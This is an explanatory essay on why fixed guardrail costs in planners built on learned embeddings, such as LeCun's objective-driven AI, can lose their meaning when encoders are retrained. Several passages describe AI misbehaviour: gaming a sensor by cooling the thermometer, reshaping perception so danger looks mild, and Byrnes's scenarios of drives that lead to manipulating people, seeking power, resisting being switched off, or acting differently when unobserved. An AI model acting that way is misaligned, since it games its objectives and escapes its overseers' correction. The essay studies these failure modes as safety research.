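# Grounding hardwired cost functions in a planner's learned latent representations

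## What is a hardwired cost in a planner that learns its own state representation?

A planner chooses actions by predicting their consequences. It needs a model of how the world responds to actions and a cost function, which gives each predicted situation a number, lower for better situations. The planner searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted total cost. Control engineers have worked this way since the 1950s, under the name of model-predictive control, and for most of that time they chose the variables themselves, such as the temperature of a tank or the angle of a joint. A rule like "anything above 90 degrees is bad" was then easy to write because they had decided which number stood for the temperature.

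Newer designs use a neural network to learn the state variables. Engineers train this network, the encoder, on video or other sensor data to turn each observation into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the state of the world. Nobody assigns a meaning to the individual numbers. A second trained network, the world model or predictor, takes the current embedding and an action and outputs the next embedding, and the planner scores these predictions. In such a system, a hardwired cost is a scoring function that takes a learned embedding as input, but that its designers fix and later training does not change. The designers have to write it without knowing in advance what the numbers in the embedding will represent, and the encoder may keep training after the function is fixed.

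The best-known proposal of this kind is Yann LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which describes an agent whose behaviour comes from minimising costs, some of them immutable. LeCun has since called the approach "objective-driven AI" and argued that it makes systems safe by design.

### One planning episode

The architecture has five main modules and a short-term memory. Perception contains the encoder and estimates the current state. The world model, which LeCun called a "predictive system" in a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), takes the current state and an imagined action and predicts the next state. The actor is the planner, which proposes and improves sequences of actions. The cost module scores states. The configurator sets up the other four modules for the task. The short-term memory stores states together with their costs.

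A very small world helps in following the loop. Take a robot in a warehouse, and let its world have only two variables: the distance $d$, in metres, to the nearest person, and the robot's own speed $v$, in metres per second. Suppose for the moment that a designer chose these variables, so that the state is simply the pair $(d, v)$. A guardrail cost is a fixed term meant to rule out unsafe states whatever the task, and here it could be

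$$g(d, v) = \max(0,\; v - d/2).$$

The robot's speed limit is half a metre per second for every metre between it and the nearest person, and any speed above the limit adds to its cost. A person stands 4 metres ahead, and the robot has to reach a shelf 5 metres ahead. The task cost is the number of metres left to the shelf when the plan ends.

1. Encode. Perception turns the observation $x$ into a state, $s[0] = \mathrm{Enc}(x)$.
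2. Propose. The actor puts forward a sequence of actions, say two seconds at 1.5 metres per second.
3. Predict. The world model computes $s[t+1] = \mathrm{Pred}(s[t], a[t])$ over and over, feeding each prediction into the next. It gives the states (2.5, 1.5) and (1, 1.5).
4. Sum the costs. The cost module scores every predicted state and adds up the scores. The guardrail gives 0.25 and then 1.0, the task cost gives 2, and the plan costs 3.25.
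5. Improve. The actor looks for a cheaper sequence. If the modules are smooth enough, it follows the gradient of the cost backwards through the world model to the actions, and otherwise it can use tree search or another method that needs no gradient. One candidate is a second at 1 metre per second and a second at 0.5. This plan never triggers the guardrail, but it leaves 3.5 metres to go, so it costs 3.5.
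6. Act. The robot carries out the first action, or the first few, of the best sequence, then observes again and starts over.

With these numbers, the planner chooses the fast plan, which brings the robot within a metre of a person at 1.5 metres per second. The planner is working correctly, but the guardrail is only one term in a sum, so other terms can outweigh it. Its weight here is too low, and any weight above 1.2 would give the slow plan the lower total cost.

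LeCun also describes a faster mode in which the agent acts without planning. A policy network, trained to imitate the planner's past results, maps the state straight to an action. The world model and the cost play no part in choosing that action; the cost module scores the state only to record it. In this mode, a guardrail can protect only through the examples on which the policy trained. The argument that follows concerns costs inside a planning loop, which is the more favourable case for guardrails.

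### What goes into the cost

The cost module has a fixed part and a learned part:

$$C(s) = \mathrm{IC}(s) + \mathrm{TC}(s), \qquad \mathrm{IC}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(s) = \sum_{j=1}^{l} v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s).$$

IC is the untrainable intrinsic cost, which measures how bad a state is for the agent right now. TC is the critic, which is trained on stored episodes to predict future values of the intrinsic cost and also lets the agent pursue subgoals. Each $\mathrm{IC}_i$ contributes one drive. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ (unrelated to the robot's speed), and can raise some drives and lower others as the task requires.

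The drives that LeCun suggests for a robot range from what he calls obvious proprioceptive measurements, meaning signals from the robot's own body, to something akin to empathy. It helps to sort them by what could measure them.

| Cost in the 2022 paper | What could measure it |
|---|---|
| Force overload; dangerous heat, electricity or chemicals; excessive power use; low energy reserves | Ordinary instruments: a load cell, a thermometer, a gas sensor, a current meter, a charge gauge |
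| Standing up and walking | Joint and tilt sensors, plus a formula for what counts as standing |
| Curiosity, new situations, actions with an observable impact | The system's own quantities, such as the error of its world model |
| Wielding a dangerous tool; seeking human company | A recogniser that can tell a knife from a spoon, or a person from a coat stand |
| Praise from humans, joy in nearby humans, human pain | No instrument; at best a trained guess from faces, voices and words |

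Most of what people would want a guardrail to cover is in the lower rows of the table. Even the two-variable robot needs both upper and lower rows. A counter on the wheels measures its speed, but a laser rangefinder measures only the distance to the nearest surface, and the robot needs recognition to tell whether that surface is a person. The upper rows also have no special status in the equations, since every $\mathrm{IC}_i$ takes the state $s$ as its input, including both the battery term and the empathy term.

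### Where the state comes from

LeCun proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, for the world model. It is trained on pairs of observations, $x$ from the past and $y$ from the future. One encoder turns $x$ into an embedding $s_x$, another turns $y$ into $s_y$, and a predictor estimates $s_y$ from $s_x$. If the model will be used for planning, the predictor also takes the action as input. The loss is the distance between the predicted embedding and the actual one. The method's main attraction is that the network never has to reproduce $y$ itself, so it can drop details that no one could predict, such as the ripples on a pond.

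The prediction error can also fall to zero without the encoder learning anything useful. If the encoder gives every image the same vector, the predictor only has to output that vector. Researchers call this collapse. The robot's images of an empty aisle and an aisle full of people would both become, say, (0, 0), and any cost on the embedding would give every plan the same score.

A regulariser, an extra term in the loss, prevents this collapse. LeCun's example in 2022 was VICReg, which expands the embeddings into longer vectors and applies its variance and covariance terms to a batch of them. The variance term penalises any coordinate whose spread over the batch falls below a threshold, so that no coordinate can go constant. The covariance term pushes the correlation between different coordinates towards zero, so that they cannot all encode the same information. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026),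 the slides of the Brown lecture, also lists newer methods. One of them, SIGReg, pushes the embeddings towards a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction, and checks this along many one-dimensional projections. Distillation methods prevent collapse by other means.

These terms all require the embedding to carry information, but none of them refers to people, distances or speeds, or fixes which coordinate holds what. LeCun acknowledges that the architectures of the encoder and predictor implicitly determine what the embedding represents and leaves out. He suggests that designers could bias the result by adding outputs that must predict variables known to matter for the task. This could get some named quantities into the embedding, but someone would have to list them first.

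### Fixed parameters and fixed meaning

LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost be immutable, closed to training and to outside modification, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". This worry is sensible, because an agent that could adjust its own drives by gradient descent might soon find it easiest to lower its cost by changing the cost function itself. Freezing the module prevents this.

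But the same paper specifies the module's input as the state "produced by the perception module", or a future state from the world model, and both of those learn. The number on which the planner acts is therefore a composition. For a present observation it is

$$\mathrm{IC}(\mathrm{Enc}(x)),$$

and for an imagined action $a$ it is $\mathrm{IC}(\mathrm{Pred}(\mathrm{Enc}(x), a))$. Immutability covers only the outermost function. A cost has fixed parameters if IC never changes. It has fixed meaning if the whole composition goes on giving the same score to the same situation in the world. The relation by which the score tracks the fact it was meant to track is called grounding, and fixed parameters do not supply it.

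Suppose two teams train encoders for the robot on the same video, and by chance the first team's embedding comes out as $z = (d, v)$ and the second team's as $z = (v, d)$. Both embeddings hold the same information. They also have the same prediction error and the same VICReg variance and covariance terms, since none of these depends on the order of the coordinates, provided that the networks that take the embedding as input change to match. Someone now writes the guardrail for the first encoder as $\max(0,\, z_2 - z_1/2)$, freezes it, and installs it on the second, where it computes $\max(0,\, d - v/2)$ instead of $\max(0,\, v - d/2)$.

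With the first encoder, the guardrail cost is 1.25 for the fast plan and 0 for the slow plan. With the second, it is 2.0 for the fast plan and 4.75 for the slow plan, although the guardrail's parameters are unchanged. Its formula now amounts to $\max(0,\, d - v/2)$, which penalizes being far from people, so the robot lowers the cost by speeding towards them. Retraining one encoder from a new random start can affect a frozen cost in much the same way as switching to the other team's encoder.

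Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates that each mix several facts, so a neat reversal is unlikely. I would expect the guardrail to become partly irrelevant instead, which is harder to notice, though the paper gives no experiment either way.

In the 2022 design, a hardwired cost can also lose its intended effect without retraining, for example through its weight. The configurator chooses the weights $u_i$. LeCun leaves open how it learns to do its job and calls it the "most mysterious" part of the proposal. If a guardrail's weight goes to zero, the guardrail no longer affects the plan, even though its submodule is intact. LeCun saw this risk and recommended that the configurator only reweight the terms of the intrinsic cost, since complex modulation could make the safety guardrails hard to control. That is good advice, but the equations set no minimum for the weights, and the robot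 above needed a weight of more than 1.2.

The configurator also "primes" perception by adjusting the encoder to extract what is relevant to the current task. A guardrail is supposed to hold for every task, but its input here is a state tailored to the current one. If the task is to read labels on shelves, for example, a well-primed encoder may drop the position of a bystander.

All the modules are differentiable, and LeCun notes that the cost's gradient can pass back into perception, for learning as well as for planning. An encoder trained on this gradient could lower the cost by representing a dangerous situation as a mild one. The JEPA recipe trains the encoder on prediction error and a regulariser, so a builder could keep the cost's gradient out of the encoder, and probably should.

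LeCun writes in the paper that his loop differs from classical optimal control in that "the world model and the cost function are learned", which seems to contradict his use of a hardwired intrinsic cost. The charitable reading is that he meant the critic, since $C$ includes TC, which is learned. But the description would also fit the intrinsic cost in practice, because a fixed function of a learned state is partly learned as a function of the world.

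### The claim that such systems are safe by design

The 2022 paper mentions safety guardrails only in passing, but they are central to LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2023), a set of slides for a talk at MIT, which defines the guardrail objective as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". Guardrail costs apply to the entire predicted trajectory, so a plan is penalized for passing through a bad state even if it ends in a good one. They also apply at every level of a hierarchy of planners. In LeCun's example of a trip from New York to Paris, one level plans how to get to the airport, a lower one plans how to walk down to the street and hail a taxi, and each has its own guardrails. Since each level also has its own embedding space, someone has to specify the guardrails separately for each.

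The same slides extend the scheme to chatbots. The system would plan an embedding of its answer, under guardrail costs for factuality, toxicity and style, before a language model turned the embedding into text, and there would be no need for fine-tuning on human ratings. "Costs minimization gives guarantees," reads one line. What minimisation can guarantee is a low score for the predicted embedding. To get from there to a harmless action, the predictor has to be accurate and the score has to mean what its author intended, and LeCun's list of unsolved problems, near the end of the talk, includes both "planning with inaccurate world models" and learning the cost modules. (Learning them, from observed behaviour, would also make them something other than hardwired.)

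In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a Paris talk in which he used nearly the same words. He was contrasting these systems with chatbots, whose makers train them first and correct their behaviour afterwards. At another event, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he described objective-driven systems with built-in guardrails as safe by construction and compared their risk to that of air travel, which careful engineering and regulation keep low. In a magazine interview reposted by AIPressRoom, he called putting drives into AI systems "the only way to make them controllable and safe", but conceded in the same answer that the architecture had not been demonstrated.

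LeCun's fullest list of guardrails dates from August 2025, when he responded on LinkedIn to a proposal by Geoffrey Hinton, a fellow Turing laureate, to give AI something like maternal instincts. He proposed to "hardwire the architecture" so that systems can only pursue the objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails", as quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. The two main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy. Below them would be many simple ones, and The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives examples such as not running people over and not swinging an arm around when people are nearby, especially with a kitchen knife in hand. The arm rule is nearly the same as the warehouse robot's. It is low-level for a person, but a planner needs to represent people,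 nearness, its own arm and knives to follow it, all in an embedding whose layout nobody specified.

LeCun's April 2026 slides at Brown keep the idea but describe guardrails as constraints. Actions come from a search that accomplishes a task "subject to safety guardrails", and guardrail objectives now "implement safety constraints". AMI Labs uses the same phrase in a company statement that Conffab quotes. A strict constraint is stronger than a term in a sum. If the robot's planner had to keep $g$ at zero, it would reject the fast plan however much time the plan saved, and nobody would have to decide how to weigh $g$ against time. The diagrams still show guardrail costs beside a task cost, so it is unclear whether the slides mean a strict constraint. Either way, the constraint is a function of the same embedding, so with the second team's encoder a strict constraint would always forbid plans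 other than the ones it was meant to forbid.

LeCun's confidence has not weakened since. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about recent incidents, including the July break-in at the software company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes and said that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them. Those agents do not have his architecture, so the incidents are no evidence against it. But his diagnosis implies that it matters a good deal to ask for the right thing, and in his own design that is the job of the cost. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he told a panel in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. He also acknowledged that developers can fine-tune language models to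 avoid dangerous answers, a milder position than in his MIT slides, where he had written that such models cannot be made non-toxic.

The jet comparison fits only some of LeCun's proposed costs so far. An aircraft's safety limits apply to airspeed, load and temperature, quantities that engineers defined before they built the aircraft and that mean the same after every overhaul. The costs that the safety claim depends on, about people and what hurts them, are not yet defined in terms of such quantities.

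Ivan Vendrov noticed the gap soon after the paper appeared and wrote about it in a fairly sympathetic post, *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*. He thought that an agent with an explicit planner and a separate world model would be easier to supervise than most, since overseers could check each plan for catastrophic states before the agent acted on it, provided that they understood the embeddings. But he observed that LeCun had not specified what the guardrail terms are or how the configurator learns to modulate them. A commenter asked how anyone could reliably point to anything in the world model, since it might be a "shifting inscrutable mess". For the warehouse robot, pointing to the distance to a person means finding the function of a few hundred unlabelled numbers that gives that distance, and finding it again whenever the encoder changes.

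## Can the cost read fixed sensors instead of the learned state?

Some costs need no search through unlabelled numbers. A battery gauge reports a quantity that engineers defined before anyone trained an encoder, and a designer can write a cost directly on its reading. Take the warehouse robot again and let $b$ be its charge, as a percentage of full. A low-battery cost could be

$$h(b) = \max(0,\; 20 - b).$$

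The cost is zero when the gauge reads 20 per cent or more and rises by one for each percentage point below that. There is no learned component between the gauge and the formula, so $h$ keeps its meaning even if the robot's owners retrain or replace the encoder. The swap of coordinates that sent the robot speeding towards people would not affect it. LeCun's other examples of this kind, such as force overloads and dangerous heat, can work the same way.

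The signal stays fixed only as long as the hardware does. A new gauge that reports volts would break $h$ just as a new encoder breaks a cost on embeddings. But whoever installs the gauge knows it is different and can calibrate it against a known charge.

### A gauge reads only the present

Suppose the robot is 50 metres from its charging dock with 30 per cent charge, and uses one percentage point for every ten metres. One plan goes straight to the dock and arrives with 25 per cent, at a cost of zero. Another makes a delivery on the way, covers 200 metres and arrives with 10 per cent, at a cost of 10. While the planner is choosing, the gauge reads 30, so $h$ is zero for both plans. To tell them apart, the planner needs the reading that each plan would lead to, but the world model predicts only embeddings, not gauge readings.

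For the battery, an engineer can get round this without the encoder by subtracting 0.1 from the present charge for every metre in the plan and applying $h$ to the result. This works because the future charge depends on little besides the present charge and the robot's own actions. But the force on the robot's bumper also depends on whether a pallet is in the way, and the robot's only information about the pallet is in its embedding. For sensors like this one, a learned function has to map the predicted embedding to the reading or to its cost.

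One option is a readout, a small function $r$ that engineers train to recover the sensor's reading from the embedding. The planner then scores an imagined state with $h(r(s))$. Although $h$ is fixed, $r$ is learned, and retraining the encoder can leave $r$ reading the wrong coordinates. Sensors make $r$ easy to repair because the robot records a camera image and a bumper force at the same instant, thousands of times a day, which gives it training pairs without human labeling.

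The other option is the critic, which skips the reading and predicts the cost itself, some way ahead.

### How the critic learns from a fixed signal

In LeCun's design, the intrinsic cost module writes triplets into the short-term memory as the agent goes along. Each holds a time, the state at that time and the intrinsic cost of that state: $(\tau, s_\tau, \mathrm{IC}(s_\tau))$. To train, the critic retrieves a past state $s_\tau$ together with the intrinsic cost at a later time $\tau+\delta$, and adjusts its parameters to reduce

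$$\lVert \mathrm{IC}(s_{\tau+\delta}) - \mathrm{TC}(s_\tau) \rVert^2 .$$

Besides this simplest version, LeCun mentions predicting discounted future costs, where distant costs count for less, or a distribution of future costs. The trained critic lets the planner estimate long-term consequences without running the world model that far ahead.

The battery makes it possible to follow this with numbers. Let the encoder take the gauge as one of its inputs, and suppose its embedding happens to come out as $z = (b, m)$, where $m$ is the distance to the dock in metres. The robot is heading for the dock with 15 per cent charge and 50 metres to go. It will arrive with 10 per cent, so the later cost will be 10. A critic of the form

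$$\mathrm{TC}(z) = 20 + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2$$

gets this right with $w_1 = -1$ and $w_2 = 0.1$, since $20 - 15 + 5 = 10$. Now the engineers retrain the encoder, and the new embedding comes out as $(m, b)$. The old critic computes $20 - 50 + 1.5 = -28.5$, so a robot that is running out of charge appears to be in an excellent state. Then the robot reaches the dock, the gauge reads 10 and the cost is 10. The squared error is about 1,482, and training on new pairs pushes the weights towards 0.1 and $-1$, where the forecast is right again.

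The gauge's fixed signal re-grounds the critic by giving it an error to correct every time the robot docks. In the warehouse example, the frozen guardrail was also wrong after the swap, but nothing in the system registered an error.

This works only if the target comes from the gauge. In LeCun's equations the intrinsic cost is a function of the state, so a new encoder would shift the targets along with the inputs, and the critic would learn to predict the wrong numbers accurately. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, ran into this problem when he published a critique of LeCun's paper, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He had pictured a hunger drive as code that checks the battery, but a commenter objected that the intrinsic cost gets its input from learned variables, not from raw sensors.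 Byrnes asked how an immutable module could read variables that keep changing, and said he was confused about it. LeCun's paper doesn't answer that question, and the simplest fix is to connect the module directly to the gauge.

Even then, the memory will still hold state vectors from before the retraining, in the old layout. If the critic trains on old and new triplets together, it will get the same situation encoded in two ways and fit neither. The designers would have to keep the original observations and re-encode them, or throw the old triplets away. LeCun also allows the memory to hold imagined states with their costs. Those costs are the system's own estimates, not gauge measurements, so training on them does nothing to tie the critic to the world.

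The largest limitation is that a critic learns about a cost by incurring it, which is tolerable for a flat battery but not for a collision with a person. Near misses and simulated collisions would help, but the critic would still have to generalize from them to cases it had never seen. After a retraining, the planner also acts on forecasts that may be badly off until enough new readings have come in. The immutable part of this design trains the critic but never scores a plan itself.

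### Goals defined on percepts

Tying a goal to raw input is an older idea than LeCun's architecture. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers it as a solution for an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world. Such a goal is no longer well defined when the agent replaces the model, but the agent's percepts, the raw inputs it receives, stay the same whatever model it adopts. His example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which always tries to maximise the values arriving in its reward channel. AIXI's models of the world are programs that output future percepts, including rewards, so it can score an imagined future on its percepts and has no gap between embedding and gauge. A JEPA deliberately avoids predicting raw input, so it needs the readout or the critic.

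De Blanc still rejects this approach because an agent's builders care about its effect on its surroundings. A reward signal is only a proxy for that effect, and it comes from a system outside the goal "that the agent may seek to manipulate". He prefers to define the goal over states of the world, and the rest of his paper covers how to translate such a goal when the model changes.

He gives no example of his objection, but a robot whose cost rises with the temperature its thermometer reports would illustrate it. The cost is meant to keep the robot away from fires, but the robot can lower it by moving away from a fire or by holding the thermometer against a cold pipe. If the second plan has the lower cost, and the world model correctly predicts its effect on the thermometer, a planner that works as designed will pick it. A warehouse robot that can only drive couldn't do this because it can't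 touch its thermometer. The danger grows with the range of actions an agent has and how well it predicts their effects on its own sensors, which is the kind of competence LeCun hopes to achieve.

Even an accurate sensor can give the agent unwanted motives. Byrnes argues that an agent with a battery cost could reason that people might not want to recharge it, which would give it a motive to sweet-talk them or to get into a position where it can recharge without asking. Pain and curiosity give it similar motives. He thinks removing these drives would not be enough, because curiosity may be essential for learning and because ordinary goals, such as designing a better solar cell, also make it useful to have power and stay switched on. This argument assumes a planner that models people and looks far ahead, so it has little force for the warehouse robot. It is a serious concern for the more general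 agent in LeCun's paper, and there is no sensor for submission to humans or empathy, the guardrails LeCun would set against such drives.

### Innate drives in brains

Animals are evidence that fixed signals and learned representations can work together. Byrnes divides the brain into a Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits the genes specify, and a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum and starts out more or less random. The genome has the same problem as LeCun's designers. In *The "short-term predictor"* (revised 2026), a chapter of his series on brain-like AI, Byrnes explains that the genome cannot hardwire a connection to the neurons that will store a learned pattern, because learning determines which neurons those are.

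His example of the solution is flinching. A golfer hears someone shout "Fore!" and half a second later a ball hits him in the face. The blow sets off a fixed signal. A learning circuit receives that signal as its supervisor, along with a large and mostly irrelevant bundle of other activity as context. It finds context lines that tend to fire about 0.3 seconds before the supervisor and connects them to its output. After enough blows, the shout alone triggers the flinch. No gene had to encode anything about golf, and if the neurons that represent the shout change, the circuit can learn the new ones.

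A hardwired flinch, for example at any rapidly growing blob in the visual field, has the advantage of working from birth, before the first blow. Byrnes thinks that brains have both hardwired and learned flinches. In his next chapter, *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning* (revised 2024), he wraps the same kind of learned circuit in a loop so that it can predict further ahead, for instance that a meal is likely within ten minutes. This looped circuit is the counterpart of LeCun's critic, and the two are linked by temporal-difference learning, in which a later prediction serves as the target for an earlier one.

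LeCun and Byrnes disagree about the anatomy. LeCun compares the immutable intrinsic cost to the amygdala. Byrnes says the amygdala is a learning part that houses predictors, which would make it the critic. He assigns the innate role to circuits that receive sensory input separately. In vision, this is probably the superior colliculus in the brainstem or a structure next to it. If he is right, an animal has two perception systems, one that learns and a cruder one that does not, and the fixed drives read the crude one. To copy this, a builder would give the robot a second, frozen detector alongside its encoder. That detector would be inaccurate. Byrnes says an innate spider detector will go off at centipedes and miss a spider that sits still and looks odd.

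Researchers disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch, as this picture assumes. In what Byrnes calls a caricature of the dispute, in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly endorses the idea. Most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would reject it, as would anyone who thinks that evolution "pretrains" the cortex. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an Asterisk essay that adopts the division into learning and steering parts, calls Byrnes's work a "remarkable synthesis", though this is only one admirer's view.

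The experimental evidence in the discussion under Byrnes's chapter is suggestive at best. Infant rats still appeared to suckle normally after surgeons removed their cortex, which fits the idea that the instinct lies outside it. A reader doubted that a simple reflex could explain how newborn opossums, after a gestation of under two weeks, climb to the pouch and find a teat. Byrnes thought that following a smell and turning at random at obstacles might be enough. He also conceded that some learning circuits in fruit flies may receive a few fixed connections that let them do better than chance from birth, though he would bet against this in humans. If the critics are right and much of the cortex comes pre-wired, innate drives had stable places to connect, and brains are weaker evidence that a fixed signal can keep up with a wholly learned representation.

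A reader commenting on Byrnes's chapter *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* noted that the learned assessors still have to keep up with the changing representations or slowly lose accuracy, and worried about this for an AI that learns fast.

### Why social drives are the hard case

Hunger and pain have sensors, but compassion and the wish for approval respond to facts that no sensor measures. Byrnes's example in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) is the thought that Jun has just told me Xiu thinks I'm cute. Some innate circuit has to react to that thought, although the thought exists only as a pattern in a learned, unlabelled store of knowledge. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem, and LeCun's "praise from humans" and "joy in nearby humans" would face it too.

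Byrnes's proposed answer begins with crude innate detectors that respond to other people's faces, voices and ways of walking. These set a flag that roughly means "thinking of another person". A predictor learns to anticipate the flag, so the flag also comes on when the person is absent but in mind. So far, this is the same mechanism as in flinching. But the flag doesn't indicate what the other person feels, so Byrnes supposes that it also briefly cuts off attention to signals from one's own body. If the cortex produces a feeling at that moment, the steering circuits can treat it as the other person's and reward or punish accordingly.

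The detectors and predictors seem solid to him, and he has a good feeling about the empathy mechanism, but he calls the particular social circuits he builds from it speculative and "oversimplified at best". The account has since become a preprint, which reached its third version in May 2026, but it is still a hypothesis about how brains might do this, and the neurons involved are largely unidentified.

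Even a correct account would not give a designer a finished cost. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) says it is still an unsolved problem to choose reward code that would produce good motives. He considers giving an AI two human drives: Sympathy Reward, which makes a friend's pleasure rewarding, and Approval Reward, which does the same for a friend's good opinion. Sympathy alone might lead a powerful agent to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, because that produces so much pleasure. The detectors can also misfire, so that the agent neglects some people or spends resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Approval is meant to restrain sympathy, but in people it may depend on real encounters in which others could catch them misbehaving. Byrnes was long undecided about whether it would survive in an agent that no one could catch. In a dialogue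 between his optimistic and pessimistic sides, the optimist hopes that adjusting some parameter could remove the need for such encounters, and the pessimist doubts it.

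## How can a cost be written as a distance between embeddings?

When no sensor measures what a designer cares about, the designer can give the planner an example of it. For instance, someone photographs a warehouse robot standing at the right shelf, and the encoder turns the photograph into an embedding. The planner then looks for actions whose predicted outcome has an embedding close to that one. The distance between the two embeddings is the most common cost in current planners that work on learned embeddings. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses it with DINOv2, an existing image encoder kept frozen, while *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses it with a small encoder and predictor trained together from raw pixels.

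The cost is

$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2, \qquad z_g = \mathrm{Enc}(o_g),$$

where $\hat z_H$ is the embedding that the world model predicts for the end of an $H$-step plan and $o_g$ is the goal image. The planner subtracts the two vectors coordinate by coordinate, squares the differences and adds them up. Suppose a toy embedding held just the metres left to the shelf and the robot's speed. A plan that ends at (1, 0.5) would then cost 1.25 against a goal of (0, 0). Half a metre per second of leftover speed costs as much as half a metre of leftover distance. Nobody chose that exchange rate, which follows from the units. In a learned embedding, it follows from how far the encoder happens to stretch each quantity.

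### One planning run

Planners usually search for a low-cost plan with the cross-entropy method, which needs no gradient. It samples many random plans, keeps the best few, and samples again near those. Zhou and colleagues compared this with following the gradient through the world model, and the cross-entropy method did better.

Maes and colleagues give their settings for Push-T, a benchmark in which a dot has to push a T-shaped block into a target position. One run goes like this:

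1. Encode. The encoder turns the recent camera frames and the goal image into embeddings of 192 numbers each.
2. Sample. The planner draws 300 random plans from a bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A plan has five steps, and each step is a block of five moves, so a plan covers 25 moves.
3. Predict. The world model rolls each plan forward.
4. Score. The planner computes the squared distance from the last predicted embedding to the goal embedding. The four embeddings before it don't count.
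5. Refit. The planner keeps the 30 cheapest plans, takes their mean and variance, and makes these the new sampling distribution.
6. Repeat. Steps 2 to 5 run 30 times on Push-T and 10 times in the other test environments.
7. Act. The dot carries out all 25 moves of the final mean plan, then the planner observes and starts again.

That comes to 9,000 plans and 45,000 predictions for 25 moves, which takes under a second because the embeddings are so small. Maes and colleagues point out that the search isn't guaranteed to find the best plan. Suppose a plan is a single number, how far to drive, and the goal is 3 metres ahead. The planner draws −1.2, −0.4, 0.3, 0.9, 1.4 and 2.1, and keeps the best two, 1.4 and 2.1. The next distribution has a mean of 1.75 and a standard deviation of 0.35, so 3 metres is more than three standard deviations from the mean, and the search may settle on a plan that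 stops short. This is less likely with 300 samples, but harder to avoid as plans get longer.

*Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026) describes the same search on a physical robot. The world model takes both camera and touch signals as input, but the cost compares only the predicted visual outcome with the goal.

### What the designers fix

The hardwired formula for $C$ has no parameters and is the same for parking a robot and for stacking cubes. Everything specific to a task comes from the goal image and the encoder.

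Unlike the coordinate formula that failed in the warehouse, a distance between embeddings doesn't change if we swap every embedding's coordinates in the same way or rotate the whole space. The second team's encoder would therefore give the same cost as the first team's, provided that it also encoded the goal image. Stretching the space does change the cost.

A goal image also contains details that aren't part of the goal. If the photograph shows a colleague standing in the aisle, the embedding may encode the colleague, and then the lowest-cost plan is one that ends with a person in the aisle. The benchmarks mostly avoid this problem. Maes and colleagues take each goal from a later timestep of the same recorded run as the starting point, so the goal is always reachable and similar to the training data.

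### When the distance tracks the world

A distance between embeddings is a useful cost only if the embeddings encode the relevant facts and nearby embeddings represent similar situations. Maes and colleagues tested the first condition by training readouts on the embeddings. On Push-T, a linear readout recovered the block's position with a correlation of 0.986 and its angle with a correlation of 0.902. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, however, none of the three models they compared encoded the cube's orientation well. A distance between such embeddings can do little to penalise a cube that lands in the right place but faces the wrong way.

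The second condition is separate from the first. In Two-Room, where an agent has to pass through a door in a wall, a linear readout recovered the agent's position from the LeWorldModel embedding with a correlation of 0.996, compared with 0.824 for DINO-WM. DINO-WM still planned better there. Maes and colleagues conclude that the planning gap does not come from a less informative embedding, and they suspect the predicted dynamics or the planning procedure. Geometry is also a difficulty, because two spots on either side of a wall are close together on the map and in the image but many steps apart for the agent.

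More encouragingly, the paths of embeddings through Push-T became straighter during training, although the loss had no term for straightness. Along a straight path, each step towards the goal reduces the distance to it, so the planner gets a steady signal of progress.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, prove a bound on how badly planning with this distance can go. They measure a plan by the probability that it ends in exactly the goal observation. Its regret $\mathcal{E}$ is the gap between the best possible plan's probability and its own. For a plan of $T$ steps they show that on average

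$$\mathcal{E} \le 2\,T\,c\,\sqrt{R},$$

where $R$ is the training risk of the encoder and predictor, taken for the worst action. The constant $c$ grows when the training data rarely contain the starting state. With $c = 1$ and $R = 0.01$, the bound is 0.2 for one step and 1 for five. A difference between two probabilities can never exceed 1, so at five steps the bound no longer rules anything out.

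The proof also requires a deterministic world for plans of several steps, and a planner that finds the exact minimum, which the cross-entropy method doesn't guarantee. The loss in the theorem prevents collapse with a contrastive term, whereas LeWorldModel and similar systems use regularisers. The theory supports choosing a moderate embedding size, because a larger one loses less information about the dynamics but needs more data to train. The growth with $T$ also fits experiments in the same paper, where planning on frozen DINOv2 features in Push-T succeeded 64.0 per cent of the time at a horizon of 25, 24.7 per cent at 50 and 6.7 per cent at 75. Combining features from two depths of the network raised the success rate at 75 to at most 14.0 per cent.

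The main limitation for a guardrail is that regret is defined only by whether the plan ends at the goal, so a plan that knocks someone over but still reaches the goal has zero regret.

### Distances with a direction

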